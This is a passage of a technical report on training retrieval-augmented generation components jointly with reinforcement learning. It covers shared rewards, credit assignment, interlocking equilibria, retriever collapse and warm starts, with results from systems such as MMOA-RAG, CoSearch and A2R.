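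Wang and colleagues compared this system with one whose ranker was trained to treat every passage containing the answer as equally good. On Quasar-T, a set of questions from internet sources, this system reached 34.2% exact match, compared with 31.9% for the other. To find out which part had improved, they paired each ranker with the same separately trained reader. Exact match was 31.8% with the ordinary ranker and 33.1% with the one trained by reinforcement learning. It rose to 34.1% when they also used the reader trained alongside that ranker, so both parts had improved. The ranker trained by reinforcement learning put a passage containing the answer first for 40.3% of questions, compared with 28.8% for the ordinary ranker.

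### One model in three roles

MMOA-RAG, which Chen and colleagues introduced in January 2025, uses one Llama-3-8B-Instruct model in three roles: query rewriter, selector and generator. The rewriter turns the question into one or more sub-questions. The fixed retriever returns ten passages in total, divided among the sub-questions. The selector, the equivalent of a reranker, lists the numbers of the passages to keep, and the generator answers from those.

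Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that a model already produces some of the time, so Chen and colleagues first use supervised fine-tuning, which they call a warm start. The rewriter learns from a public set of rewritten queries, and the generator learns from correct answers. For the selector, they label a passage as useful if it shares any word with the question or the correct answer, ignoring very common words. This rule is loose because retrievers tend to return passages that share words with the question, so it teaches the selector how to write a valid list more than how to judge which passages are useful.

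After the warm start, each role $i$ receives the reward

$$R_i = \text{F1} + P_i - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{output}_i)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\text{output}_i)}.$$

The F1 score of the final answer is the same for all three roles. The last term discourages each role from drifting away from the warm-started model, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, with a weight $\beta$ between 0.06 and 0.2. The penalty $P_i$ is zero unless the role breaks a rule:

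| Role | Penalty | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | −0.5 | More than four sub-questions |
| Selector | −1 | Repeated passage numbers or wrong format |
| Generator | −0.5 | Answer longer than a set limit |

The selector's penalty is as large as the reward for a perfect answer. The system also restricts the selector's output to digits, commas and the word "Document" to make valid lists easier to produce.

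The training method is multi-agent PPO. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the forerunner of GRPO, is one of the older algorithms that train a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward. The multi-agent version applies this to several policies that share a reward. For each batch of questions, MMOA-RAG goes through these steps:

1. It runs the whole pipeline and records each role's input, output and reward.
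2. The critic predicts the final reward before each token that a role wrote.
3. The system computes each token's advantage from the difference between what the critic predicted and what happened next.
4. It updates the language model on the outputs of all three roles and trains the critic to predict better.

Step 3 uses a formula called generalised advantage estimation:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

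Here $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction before token $t$, and $r_t$ is zero except at the role's last token. MMOA-RAG sets $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 before the selector's second-to-last token and 0.6 before its last, and the final reward is 0.8. The last token's advantage is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. The second-to-last token's advantage is $(0.6 - 0.5) + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.29$, close to the difference of 0.3 between the final reward and the critic's prediction before that token.

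The critic's prediction for the selector is based partly on the retrieved passages. If the rewriter's sub-questions retrieved excellent passages, the critic predicts a high reward, and the selector gets little credit for those passages. But the prediction can't account for what the generator will write, so randomness in the generator's answer still affects the selector's advantage.

The update in step 4 maximises

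$$\sum_i \sum_t \min\big(\rho_t^i A_t^i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t^i,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A_t^i\big),$$

where $\rho_t^i$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function sets the same kind of limit on each update as in GRPO, here about 20% in either direction. The outer sum runs over the three roles, but all three gradients act on the same parameters. Chen and colleagues chose a shared model mainly to save computation and memory. They acknowledge that sharing can make training unstable when there are many agents, and argue that this is rarely a problem with three.

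### Where MMOA-RAG's gains come from

Chen and colleagues tested the system on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions are multi-hop (they need facts from several passages), and on AmbigQA, whose questions are single-hop. The F1 scores were:

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 46.49 | 44.51 | 45.92 |
| MMOA-RAG after the warm start | 44.69 | 42.97 | 46.71 |
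| MMOA-RAG after reinforcement learning | 48.29 | 46.40 | 48.59 |

The full system beat the best baseline by 1.80 and 1.89 points on the two multi-hop datasets and by 2.67 points on AmbigQA. Reinforcement learning accounts for only 1.88 points of the AmbigQA gain, because the warm-started pipeline was already 0.79 points ahead. On the multi-hop datasets, the warm-started pipeline was behind the best baseline, and reinforcement learning added about 3.5 points.

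An example from HotpotQA shows how reinforcement learning changed what the rewriter and selector did. The question asks for the former name of the conference in which the Vermont Catamounts men's soccer team plays. After the warm start, the rewriter produced one sub-question. None of the ten retrieved passages contained the answer, but the selector kept eight of them, and the generator answered incorrectly. After reinforcement learning, the rewriter added a second sub-question about the conference's earlier name. The search then returned a passage with the answer, and the selector kept only that passage.

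To measure what each role contributes, Chen and colleagues removed roles from the pipeline and trained the remaining ones jointly. Removing the rewriter lowered F1 on HotpotQA from 48.29 to 47.07. Removing the selector lowered it by only 0.35 points, to 47.94. Without the selector, F1 also fell by 0.21 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and about one point on AmbigQA.

In another experiment, they kept all three roles in the pipeline but left one out of the joint training. Performance fell least when they left out the selector. They suggest that the generator had learned to ignore unhelpful passages, so the selector mattered less. This would be an example of compensation, but there may be an additional reason. On HotpotQA, the selector wasn't helping even before reinforcement learning, when the pipeline scored 45.00 without it and 44.69 with it. A generator that received all ten passages therefore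 had no errors of omission to make up for. After joint training, the selector improved the score slightly.

This second experiment is also hard to interpret. The roles share parameters, so training can still change the selector even when its outputs are left out of the training objective. No version used reinforcement learning on the generator alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a better generator could have achieved without changing the other roles.

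Chen and colleagues trained MMOA-RAG with a retriever called Contriever and then tested it with two others, BGE and E5. All the main systems scored higher with the new retrievers, but MMOA-RAG's lead shrank to 0.3–0.7 points with BGE and 0.4–1.4 points with E5. Some of what the roles learned may have been specific to Contriever. Better retrieval also leaves fewer mistakes for any training method to correct.

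Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, later ran MMOA-RAG with a different language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven datasets. Its average F1 was 45.57, compared with 44.72 for a system that used reinforcement learning only on the query rewriter and 44.18 for one that used it only on the selector. Training all the roles together therefore scored about one point higher.

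### Grouping searches for GRPO

MMOA-RAG writes all its queries before it reads any passages. A search agent, by contrast, is a language model that can search, read the results and decide whether to search again. Search-R1, a widely used example, learns to do this through reinforcement learning with a fixed search engine. CoSearch, a system from April 2026, trains a ranker together with the agent. For each query, a fixed retriever finds 50 passages. The ranker, a separate language model, reads these passages, the original question and the agent's query, then writes a short analysis and ranks the best five. The agent can search up to six times before it answers.

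CoSearch trains both models with GRPO, which compares each output's reward with the average for its group. This comparison is fair only if every output in the group responds to the same input. If a group mixed an easy question with a hard one, outputs for the easy question would score above average even if they were poor, and GRPO would reinforce them.

The agent meets this condition because it makes eight attempts at every question. The ranker usually does not, because the agent words its queries differently in each attempt and gets different candidates, so the ranker rarely receives the same input twice. The system could sample eight rankings for each search, but the agent would then have to continue from each one to determine whether it led to a right answer. With eight attempts per question and up to six searches per attempt, that could require $8 \times 6 \times 8 = 384$ continuations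 per question.

CoSearch avoids this cost by forming groups from searches that have already taken place. For each question, it does the following:

1. It separates searches in which at least one of the 50 candidates contains the correct answer from those in which none does.
2. Within each set, it compares a query with the first query of each existing group. If their token F1 is at least 0.8, the query joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one.
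3. It discards groups with fewer than three searches.

For example, "Jay-Z record label" and "Jay-Z current record label" share three words, which gives an F1 of $2 \times 3/(3+4) = 0.86$, so they belong together. "Izzo (H.O.V.A.) performer record label" shares only two words with the first query, so its F1 is 0.5 and it starts a new group.

Grouping queries by word overlap can put searches with different meanings together. In training, queries about the operator of the Embassy of Northern Cyprus "in Istanbul", "in Kemerhisar" and "in Samsun" were grouped because they differ by a single word, though the ranker's success may depend on which place the agent named. The grouping was still useful, since putting all searches for a question into one group instead lowered CoSearch's average score more than any other ablation that completed training.

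### What the ranker learns from the answer score

The ranker's reward combines relevance with the score of the agent's final answer. Relevance is measured by whether a passage containing the correct answer ranks in the top one, three or five.

When the candidates include the answer, the ranker can earn reward for both relevance and the agent's answer. One training question was which town has an island with a community building from 1911–12. The ranker put a passage with the correct answer, Harpswell, first, which earned 1 for relevance, and the agent answered correctly, which brought the total to 2. When no candidate contains the answer, relevance is zero whatever the ranker does, and only the agent's answer counts. Another question was whether two films come from the same country. None of the passages contained the correct answer, the word "yes", but the ranker still received a total reward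 of 1 because the agent answered correctly.

The second case matters for multi-hop questions. In the earlier question about the director of *Jaws*, a search for the director's name may return only passages that don't mention Cincinnati. The relevance signal then gives the ranker no credit for a passage that names Spielberg, even though the agent needs that name, and only the final answer can show that the passage helped.

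The average F1 scores on seven question-answering datasets were:

| System | 7B agent | 3B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.533 | 0.428 |
| Agent with the retriever only | 0.546 | 0.440 |
| Agent with a fixed ranker | 0.553 | 0.460 |
| CoSearch | 0.568 | 0.471 |
| Agent with oracle ranking | 0.626 | 0.558 |

The oracle moves any candidate that contains the correct answer to the top. Both versions of CoSearch use a 7-billion-parameter ranker. CoSearch improved on Search-R1 by 6.6% with the larger agent and 10.0% with the smaller one. An agent with a fixed ranker also beat Search-R1, and joint training accounts for less than half of CoSearch's improvement. CoSearch scored 0.015 higher than the fixed-ranker version with the larger agent and 0.011 higher with the smaller one.

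The fixed ranker had learned from the same relevance signal, but on questions from two public datasets instead of the agent's own queries. CoSearch's ranker therefore has two advantages over it: practice on the agent's queries and feedback from the agent's answers. An ablation with the 7B agent helps to separate them:

| Version | Single-hop F1 | Multi-hop F1 | Published average | Average over seven datasets |
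|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSearch | 0.619 | 0.529 | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| Relevance only | 0.612 | 0.508 | 0.560 | 0.553 |
| Answer score only | 0.591 | 0.513 | 0.552 | 0.546 |
| All searches for a question in one group | 0.595 | 0.503 | 0.549 | 0.542 |
| One shared model | 0.613 | 0.518 | 0.559 | 0.559 |

In the published averages, a ranker trained on the answer score alone (0.552) was no better than the fixed ranker (0.553), while one trained on relevance alone was slightly better (0.560). These averages were not all calculated the same way. Those for CoSearch and the shared model are averages over all seven datasets, three single-hop and four multi-hop. The other three are midpoints between the single-hop and multi-hop scores, which gives the single-hop datasets too much weight. The last column corrects this by weighting every dataset equally.

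The corrected figures are less favourable to a shared reward. With the answer score alone, the system did no better than an agent with no ranker (0.546). With relevance alone, it matched the fixed ranker (0.553), so training on the agent's own queries did not measurably help. The system did better only when it used both signals.

Results by question type suggest why the combination works. Removing the answer score lowered performance by 0.021 on multi-hop questions but only 0.007 on single-hop ones. This fits the *Jaws* example, in which the relevance signal misses a passage that supplies an intermediate fact. Removing the relevance signal lowered performance by 0.028 on single-hop questions, where the agent usually needs a passage containing the answer. The answer score is also a noisy signal for the ranker, since it depends on everything the agent does after reading the passages.

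Good ranking matters less when the agent receives more passages. CoSearch's lead over the fixed ranker fell from 0.025 with one passage per search to 0.012 with ten. An agent that reads ten passages can find the useful one itself, much as MMOA-RAG's generator still worked acceptably without a selector.

CoSearch's agent also searched less often, 1.67 times per question compared with 2.62 for the agent with the fixed ranker. The developers attribute this to better passages making further searches unnecessary. That cannot be the whole reason, because the agent with no ranker searched only 2.05 times per question and gave worse answers than the one with the fixed ranker.

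### Adding to the shared reward

CoSearch supplements the answer score with a measure of relevance. Another option is to score the answer several times during a search. M-ASK, the system that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2026, has five roles that plan, search, summarise results, update a record of findings and write the answer. During training, it writes a provisional answer $a_t$ after every search $t$. The roles that search, summarise and update then share the reward

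$$r^{(t)} = \text{F1}(a_t, a^*) - \text{F1}(a_{t-1}, a^*).$$

Suppose the provisional answer scores 0 before the first search, then 0.5, 0.5 and 1 after each of the three searches. The searches earn 0.5, 0 and 0.5. A single final reward would give each of them 1, including the second, which left the score unchanged. These rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one, so the roles still work toward the best final answer. A search that only finds an intermediate fact earns nothing immediately, but it still receives credit because training also counts later rewards.

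When Chen and colleagues trained all the roles on the final F1 alone, the average score fell by 3.91 points on single-hop questions and 15.23 points on multi-hop questions. They conclude that a single shared score, as in MMOA-RAG, is poorly suited to long searches. Their method takes more computation, because the model must write an answer after every search.

A high F1 score also doesn't show that the passages support the answer. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, argue that a shared F1 reward barely penalises unsupported claims. Their example is an answer that correctly dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889 and then adds details about rivets and iron parts that the passage does not mention. The example supports their argument only weakly, because F1 penalises every additional word. If the reference is just "1889", the extra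 details lower the score from about 0.29 to 0.08. The argument applies better to a short answer that comes from the generator's training and that the passages do not support. Such an answer can earn full reward, and the selector is then rewarded for choosing passages that contributed nothing.

Jia and colleagues subtract an estimate of hallucination risk from the F1 score. A small network, trained on a separate dataset to tell true answers from false ones, makes this estimate from the generator's internal activity. With Qwen3-8B as the language model, 21.24% of the system's answers on a hallucination benchmark contained unsupported claims, compared with 31.98% for MMOA-RAG. Its average F1 on three datasets was higher, at 48.99 against 47.70.

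### Shared or separate models

The systems also differ in how much of the model their components share. MMOA-RAG and M-ASK use one model for every role. CoSearch and CoRAG (Song and colleagues) each use two separate models. In the system from Jia and colleagues, all roles use the same language model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of additional weights, and training changes only the adapters.

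When CoSearch used one model for both ranking and searching instead of two, average F1 fell from 0.568 to 0.559. CoSearch attributes the drop to conflict between the gradients for the two tasks, but one model also has half as many parameters as two, so conflict may not be the only cause. The shared model still scored higher than the fixed ranker.

Separate adapters alone did not improve performance. When Jia and colleagues removed the hallucination penalty and trained on F1 alone, average F1 fell by 2.59 points to 46.40. MMOA-RAG, which has no separate adapters, scored 47.70, although the two systems also estimate advantages differently. Separate adapters make experiments easier to interpret, because freezing one keeps that role unchanged. Jia and colleagues froze each role in turn after its warm start and let the other two learn. The results were worse every time, and freezing the generator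 did the most harm.

Separate models also allow the components to differ in size, within limits. CoSearch trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with a 7-billion-parameter ranker, but training diverged and crashed when the ranker had only 3 billion parameters. CoSearch reports that the smaller ranker could not reliably write a valid ordering from 50 candidates.

### Repeated runs

Reinforcement learning can give different results from run to run, even with the same data and settings. Wang and colleagues averaged their main results over five runs and reported standard errors of 0.1 to 0.6 points, which implies that individual runs typically varied by about 0.2 to 1.3 points. The published scores for MMOA-RAG and CoSearch have no error bars and do not appear to be averages of repeated runs. If their runs vary by similar amounts, chance could explain several of the smaller differences, such as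 the 0.35 points that MMOA-RAG's selector adds on HotpotQA or the 0.9 points that CoSearch loses with a shared model.

Longer training can produce much larger differences between methods. The M-ASK experiments included ten runs of Search-R1. Performance collapsed to near zero in one of them by step 200, in seven by step 500 and in nine by step 1,000. None of the ten M-ASK runs collapsed. CoSearch's published training curves cover only 100 steps, so they do not show whether its two models would remain stable for longer.

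## Why can components with the same goal still settle on a poor solution?

Two components that share a reward don't have conflicting goals, but they can still get stuck on a poor solution. In an earlier example, the reranker put the key document last, the generator relied on the last document, and changing only one of them would not have raised the reward. That example assumed that the two had already reached this point. A study of a simpler system explains how training can lead to such a point and what keeps the system there.

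### Picking a sentence for a classifier

Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, analysed classifiers that must base each prediction on a short excerpt of a text, so that the excerpt can serve as an explanation. Suppose the task is to tell from a beer review whether the reviewer liked the aroma. A selector reads the whole review and picks a sentence. A predictor sees only that sentence and predicts the label. Both train to reduce the same prediction error, and nobody tells the selector which sentence is about the aroma. (Yu and colleagues call the selector a "generator", but in this report that word means the language model that writes the answer.)

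Training a reranker and a generator on an outcome reward has the same structure. The reranker makes a discrete choice, the generator learns only from what it receives, and no label marks the right choice.

The predictor in these experiments, however, is a small network that starts with word vectors and no ability to judge reviews, so it learns the task only from the sentences the selector passes on. A generator can already read, and it can answer some questions from memory. A reranker also usually passes on several documents, so a good document may reach the generator alongside the bad ones.

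### The interlocking game

Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a review of two sentences, one more informative than the other. The selector can choose either sentence, and the predictor can fit itself to either. Both receive the same payoff, which is the prediction loss with a minus sign:

| | Predictor relies on good sentence | Predictor relies on bad sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Selector picks good sentence** | −1 | −10 |
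| **Selector picks bad sentence** | −20 | −2 |

The payoff is highest, at −1, when the selector and predictor both use the good sentence. This is a Nash equilibrium, since the payoff falls to −20 if only the selector changes and to −10 if only the predictor does. Both using the bad sentence, for a payoff of −2, is also an equilibrium. If only the selector switches to the good sentence, the predictor can't use it and the payoff falls to −10. If only the predictor switches, the payoff falls to −20. Yu and colleagues call this interlocking, because each component's choice makes it worse for the other to switch alone.

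The table also shows how far each component must lean toward the good sentence before the other prefers it. Let $q$ be the probability that the predictor relies on the bad sentence. The selector's expected payoff is $-(1-q) - 10q = -1 - 9q$ from the good sentence and $-20(1-q) - 2q = -20 + 18q$ from the bad one. It prefers the good sentence only if

$$-1 - 9q > -20 + 18q, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q < \tfrac{19}{27} \approx 0.70.$$

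Let $p$ be the probability that the selector picks the bad sentence. The predictor prefers to rely on the good one only if

$$-1 - 19p > -10 + 8p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

If both probabilities are below their thresholds, both components move toward the good sentence, and if both are above, they move toward the bad one. If only one is above its threshold, the outcome depends on how fast each component learns. Suppose both start at one half and each changes its probability in proportion to the slope of the payoff. The selector moves toward the good sentence, while the predictor moves toward the bad one. If they learn at the same rate, the selector's probability falls below its threshold of one third before the predictor's rises above its own, and both settle on the good sentence. If the predictor learns twice as fast, both settle on the bad one.

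Improving how each component learns on its own does not remove the problem. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) considers learners that do almost as well as the best fixed action would have done against whatever their partner played. In a game that gives both players a reward of 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B and 0 if they differ, two such learners can still converge on B.

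### Why extreme policies are stable

Yu and colleagues also prove a general result. Let $\mathcal{L}(\pi, \theta)$ be the loss when the selector follows policy $\pi$ and the predictor has parameters $\theta$. Suppose that the predictor always adapts fully to the selector, so that the loss depends only on the selector's policy:

$$\mathcal{L}^*(\pi) = \min_\theta \mathcal{L}(\pi, \theta).$$

$\mathcal{L}^*$ is concave in $\pi$ by the theorem, so if the selector mixes two policies, the loss is at least as high as the weighted average of the losses of each policy alone.

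With a fixed predictor, the loss from a mixture of two policies is exactly the weighted average of their separate losses, because each sentence contributes in proportion to how often the selector picks it. But a single predictor trained on the mixture has to handle both policies, so two predictors, each specialised in one policy, would do at least as well, and usually better.

In the two-sentence game, the fully adapted loss is the smaller of $1 + 19p$ and $10 - 8p$, where $p$ is the probability that the selector picks the bad sentence. The loss is 1 when the selector always picks the good sentence, rises to 7.33 at $p = 1/3$, and falls to 2 when the selector always picks the bad one. Both extremes, or corners, are therefore local minima. If a selector that always picks the bad sentence starts to pick the good one 10% of the time, the loss rises from 2 to 2.8. The selector would have to pick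 the good sentence more than two thirds of the time before picking it more often reduced the loss. Training that follows the slope therefore returns to the corner where the selector always picks the bad sentence.

Concavity allows such traps but does not guarantee them. If a single predictor could achieve its lowest possible loss on every sentence, whichever ones the selector favoured, the loss would be a straight line sloping down toward the good sentence. The selector could follow that slope from any starting point.

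### A second predictor that reads everything

Yu and colleagues propose a remedy, A2R (attention-to-rationale), that adds a second predictor during training. This predictor takes the whole text as input, with each part weighted by the selector's probability of choosing it, so it keeps learning from a good sentence that the selector rarely picks. The selector learns from this predictor's loss and from a penalty on the gap between the two predictors' outputs. After training, only the predictor that takes the selected sentence as input is used.

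Under certain assumptions, the loss of the weighted version is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. However, that minimum may give the worse sentence more weight, because the predictor can use both sentences at once. The penalty for disagreement is meant to correct this by favoring a solution that also works with a single sentence.

To test whether A2R escapes interlocking, Yu and colleagues created it on purpose. They first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each review, which usually describes the beer's appearance, and then trained the whole system to judge aroma or palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). In the results below, selection F1 measures the overlap between the chosen words and those that human annotators marked as relevant:

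| Aspect and epochs of misleading pre-training | Standard method: accuracy | Standard method: selection F1 | A2R: accuracy | A2R: selection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 84.5 | 69.2 |
| Aroma, 20 | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.0 | 46.3 |
| Palate, 10 | 77.3 | 5.5 | 82.8 | 45.5 |
| Palate, 20 | 75.6 | 0.6 | 76.7 | 0.6 |

After 20 epochs of misleading training on palate, the standard method picked the opening sentence of every beer review, although that sentence contained the relevant passage in only 0.2% of them. It still classified about three quarters of the reviews correctly, presumably because people who like one aspect of a beer tend to like the others. For aroma, increasing the misleading training from 10 to 20 epochs lowered the standard method's selection F1 by 50 points but its accuracy by only 6. Someone who monitored only the final score, which is all an outcome reward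 measures, could easily miss the failure.

A2R did much better in three of the four cases but failed in the last. Yu and colleagues then removed the penalty, so only the weighted predictor guided the selector. In theory this version cannot interlock, but it also failed, choosing the opening sentence 97.3% of the time. They suggest that the overtrained predictor had almost stopped responding to gradients. If so, a loss with a single minimum is not enough when training can make little progress towards it.

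On the original data, without misleading pre-training, the differences were smaller. A2R raised selection F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, while accuracy rose by less than a point. For appearance, where the researchers saw no severe interlocking, selection F1 was almost unchanged. For aroma and palate, the standard method wrongly chose the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven epochs.

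Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that A2R and similar remedies only mitigate interlocking, because the selector still learns from a predictor that has adapted to the selector's past choices. Their method, GenSPP, maintains a population of selectors and holds each one fixed while training a predictor for it from scratch, so no predictor has adapted to an earlier selector. It then keeps the selectors that score well, recombines them and adds random changes.

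On a hate speech dataset, GenSPP reached a selection F1 of 42.6, compared with 36.2 for the best competing method, but its classification F1 was lower, at 69.7 against 73.9. When Ruggeri and Signorelli started the systems with a selector trained to pick the first word, selection F1 for one competitor, FR, fell from 31.2 to 7.2, while its classification score fell by only about a point. GenSPP still reached a selection F1 of 42.8, but only one selector in its initial population had been trained this way, so it had an easier start.

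These results support the claim that several existing remedies leave systems vulnerable, but Ruggeri and Signorelli did not test A2R. G-RAT, a competitor that uses a similar weighted guide, lost less than two points from the bad start. GenSPP is also slow. Even with tiny networks and texts of at most 30 tokens, a run on the hate-speech data took about 78 minutes, compared with 4 for the other methods. Training a new language model for every candidate reranker would be impractical.

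Letting the generator read documents beyond those the reranker ranks highest can provide some of A2R's benefit with less compute. EMDR², for example, trains its generator on all 50 retrieved documents together, so the generator can still use a good document that the retriever ranks low among them.

### Judging an action by an untrained partner

Interlocking explains why a bad pair of habits persists, and relative overgeneralisation is one explanation of how it forms. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes relative overgeneralisation as happening when the actions of a worse equilibrium earn a higher average reward with an arbitrary partner than those of a better one. A learner then avoids the best action because it has only tried that action with a partner that hasn't yet learned how to respond.

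The standard example is the climbing game from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Players A and B each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff shown:

| | $b_0$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best pair is $(a_0, b_0)$, which gives a shared reward of 11. But if both A and B start by choosing at random, A's average reward is −6.3 for $a_0$, −7.7 for $a_1$ and 3.7 for $a_2$, so A learns to play $a_2$. B's average reward is −6.3 for $b_0$, −5.7 for $b_1$ and 1.7 for $b_2$, so B learns to play $b_2$, and their shared reward is only 5.

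They can improve from there, but only one step at a time. With A playing $a_2$, B learns that $b_1$ gives a reward of 6. With B playing $b_1$, A learns that $a_1$ gives 7. Claus and Boutilier's simulated learners followed this path and then stayed at $(a_1, b_1)$, where either player would lower the reward by changing its action alone. For $a_0$ to become A's best choice when B otherwise plays $b_1$, B would have to play $b_0$ more than 77% of the time, and B has no incentive to do so while A avoids $a_0$.

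The two-sentence game has the same feature. When the selector picks at random, the predictor's average reward is −10.5 if it relies on the good sentence and −6 if it relies on the bad one.

A similar case could arise in retrieval when a user asks about a country's steel output. One candidate document is a statistical table with the exact figure, and another is a news article with a rounded one. If the generator cannot yet read tables, the table leads to wrong answers, and the reranker learns to choose the article. The generator then gets no practice with tables, even though the pair would do better if the generator learned to read them.

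Giving the learners more information about each other does not necessarily help. Claus and Boutilier compared learners that ignored their partner with learners that observed its actions and estimated its habits, and found little difference. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the climbing game to show that a critic with access to both players' actions gives, on average, the same policy gradient as separate critics.

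Optimistic learning can help components avoid a poor solution by judging an action by how well it could turn out with a suitable partner, instead of by its average result. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), optimistic updates reached the payoff of 11 in the climbing game, while the same method without them stopped at a local optimum. The game is still a standard test of whether an algorithm can escape local optima, for example in *QSIM* (2026).

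But optimism works less well when rewards are noisy, as they are in question answering. In the earlier example, the generator answers correctly 80% of the time from a good document set and 30% from a bad one. If the reranker judged each set by the best of eight sampled answers, the bad set would earn full reward 94% of the time and the good set almost always, so most of the difference between them would disappear. Claus and Boutilier also found that pure optimism did poorly in a game with two equally good solutions, because each player assumed the other would match its choice. Combining optimism with estimates of the partner's actual behaviour worked better.

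### Collapse and cold starts in retrieval

An appendix to the original RAG paper, by Lewis and colleagues, reports a similar failure in retrieval. In preliminary experiments on some tasks, such as story generation, the retriever would "collapse" and return the same documents whatever the input. The generator then learned to ignore the documents, and the system performed no better than its generator, BART, on its own.

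This collapse is also an equilibrium. If the documents never change, reading them doesn't increase the generator's reward. If the generator ignores them, every document leads to the same expected reward, so the gradient on the retriever's scores is zero. It differs from the equilibrium in the two-sentence game because trying a better document leaves the expected reward unchanged, whereas trying the good sentence lowers it.

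Lewis and colleagues suggest that collapse may happen because some tasks have less need for facts, or because longer outputs give the retriever less informative gradients. If the task has little need for facts, collapse is less of a failure, since a story may not need an encyclopedia. They also saw a harmless version on MS MARCO, a set of search questions. For questions that were unlikely to benefit from retrieval, the system learned to fetch one set of documents, which apparently served as a signal that there was nothing useful to read. They give no figures for the collapse, so it is hard to tell how often it happened or how much it hurt performance on tasks where documents would have helped.

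REALM (Guu et al.) describes a cold-start problem in which an untrained retriever returns unrelated documents, the reader learns to ignore them, and the retriever then gets no useful gradient and cannot improve. Guu et al. avoided this with a warm start, training each component separately before joint training. The retriever first learned the Inverse Cloze Task, which is to find the document that a given sentence came from. This task requires no labels, because any text supplies both the question and the answer. The reader started as BERT, which had already learned to fill in missing words.

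A warm start is only useful if the joint task then rewards the components for using documents. A model can guess many missing words from the rest of the sentence, so Guu and colleagues removed names and dates, which more often require outside knowledge. Before any training on questions, the retriever placed the right answer among its top five passages for 38.5% of test questions. When they removed random words instead, that figure fell to 24.2%, and exact match after training on questions fell from 38.2% to 32.3%. These results support the idea that the retriever learns less when the model can often do the task without documents. The published ablations do not include a run without the warm start, so they do not measure the effect of the cold-start problem that the developers described.

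Warm starts are now routine. In the first stage of *ImpRAG* (2025), the system treats the top five passages from an existing retriever as if they were correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists instability without a pretrained retriever as one of the main difficulties of joint training.

An untrained component can make a system worse even if it would help once trained. In *CoHyDE*, Senthil, Hathidara and Schreiber (2026) train a language model to rewrite a user's request as a description of a suitable software tool, and an encoder to search a catalogue with that description. On standard requests that need tools from a single domain, a trained encoder scored 84.2 out of 100 on a ranking measure when it searched with the original request, but 73.4 when it used descriptions from an untrained rewriter. A designer who judged the rewriter by that score would have removed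 it. But after they warmed up both components and trained them in alternation for three rounds, the pair scored 86.8. The training signal was the quality of the search rather than of an answer, so CoHyDE is only a partial parallel to a retriever and a generator.

### Does a pretrained generator prevent interlocking?

The bad equilibrium in the two-sentence game depends on the predictor scoring worse with the good sentence (−10) than with the bad one it is used to (−2). A pretrained language model may not have this weakness, because it can probably find an answer stated plainly in a good document even if training has only given it poor ones. If its score with the good sentence were −1.5 instead of −10, the selector would gain by switching to that sentence, and the bad pair would no longer be an equilibrium.

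This argument holds only if the generator can still read a good document after training on bad ones, and that training may teach it to rely on memory instead. The ability to read documents also offers little protection against collapse, which requires only that the generator stop using them. Lewis and colleagues saw collapse even though their generator, BART, was pretrained.

The retrieval results so far mostly favour the argument. In the EMDR² experiments, the retriever reached the same recall whether or not it had started with relevance labels. If the components' early behaviour had determined the outcome, the two runs would probably have reached different recall. Cao and colleagues also started from pretrained components, and their retriever improved considerably during joint training on a small collection. Their generator was GPT-2, with only 124 million parameters, so a very capable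 generator does not seem to be necessary. However, none of these systems started from scratch, and a retriever can improve without reaching the best solution.

Results from selective rationalization suggest the opposite. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small networks in several existing methods with BERT. Selection F1 for aroma fell from 41.8 to 32.0 with the standard method and from 52.9 to 38.4 with G-RAT. For 48% of test reviews, the standard method with BERT classified the review correctly from an excerpt that covered at most a fifth of the relevant words and was at least 30% punctuation and function words.

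Yuan and colleagues give two explanations. BERT mixes information from the whole text into its representation of every word, so the representations become similar and the selector has trouble distinguishing relevant words from irrelevant ones. A powerful predictor can also learn to make correct predictions from bad selections, so training no longer pushes the selector to improve them.

The first explanation applies less to retrieval, because a retriever usually encodes each passage separately. The second could apply to any strong generator. But a classifier with two labels is a special case, because a selector that has read the whole review can signal the label through its choice, such as by picking a comma for positive reviews and a full stop for negative ones. A reranker could do something similar for yes-or-no questions, but it could hardly convey an open-ended answer such as "Cincinnati"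 this way.

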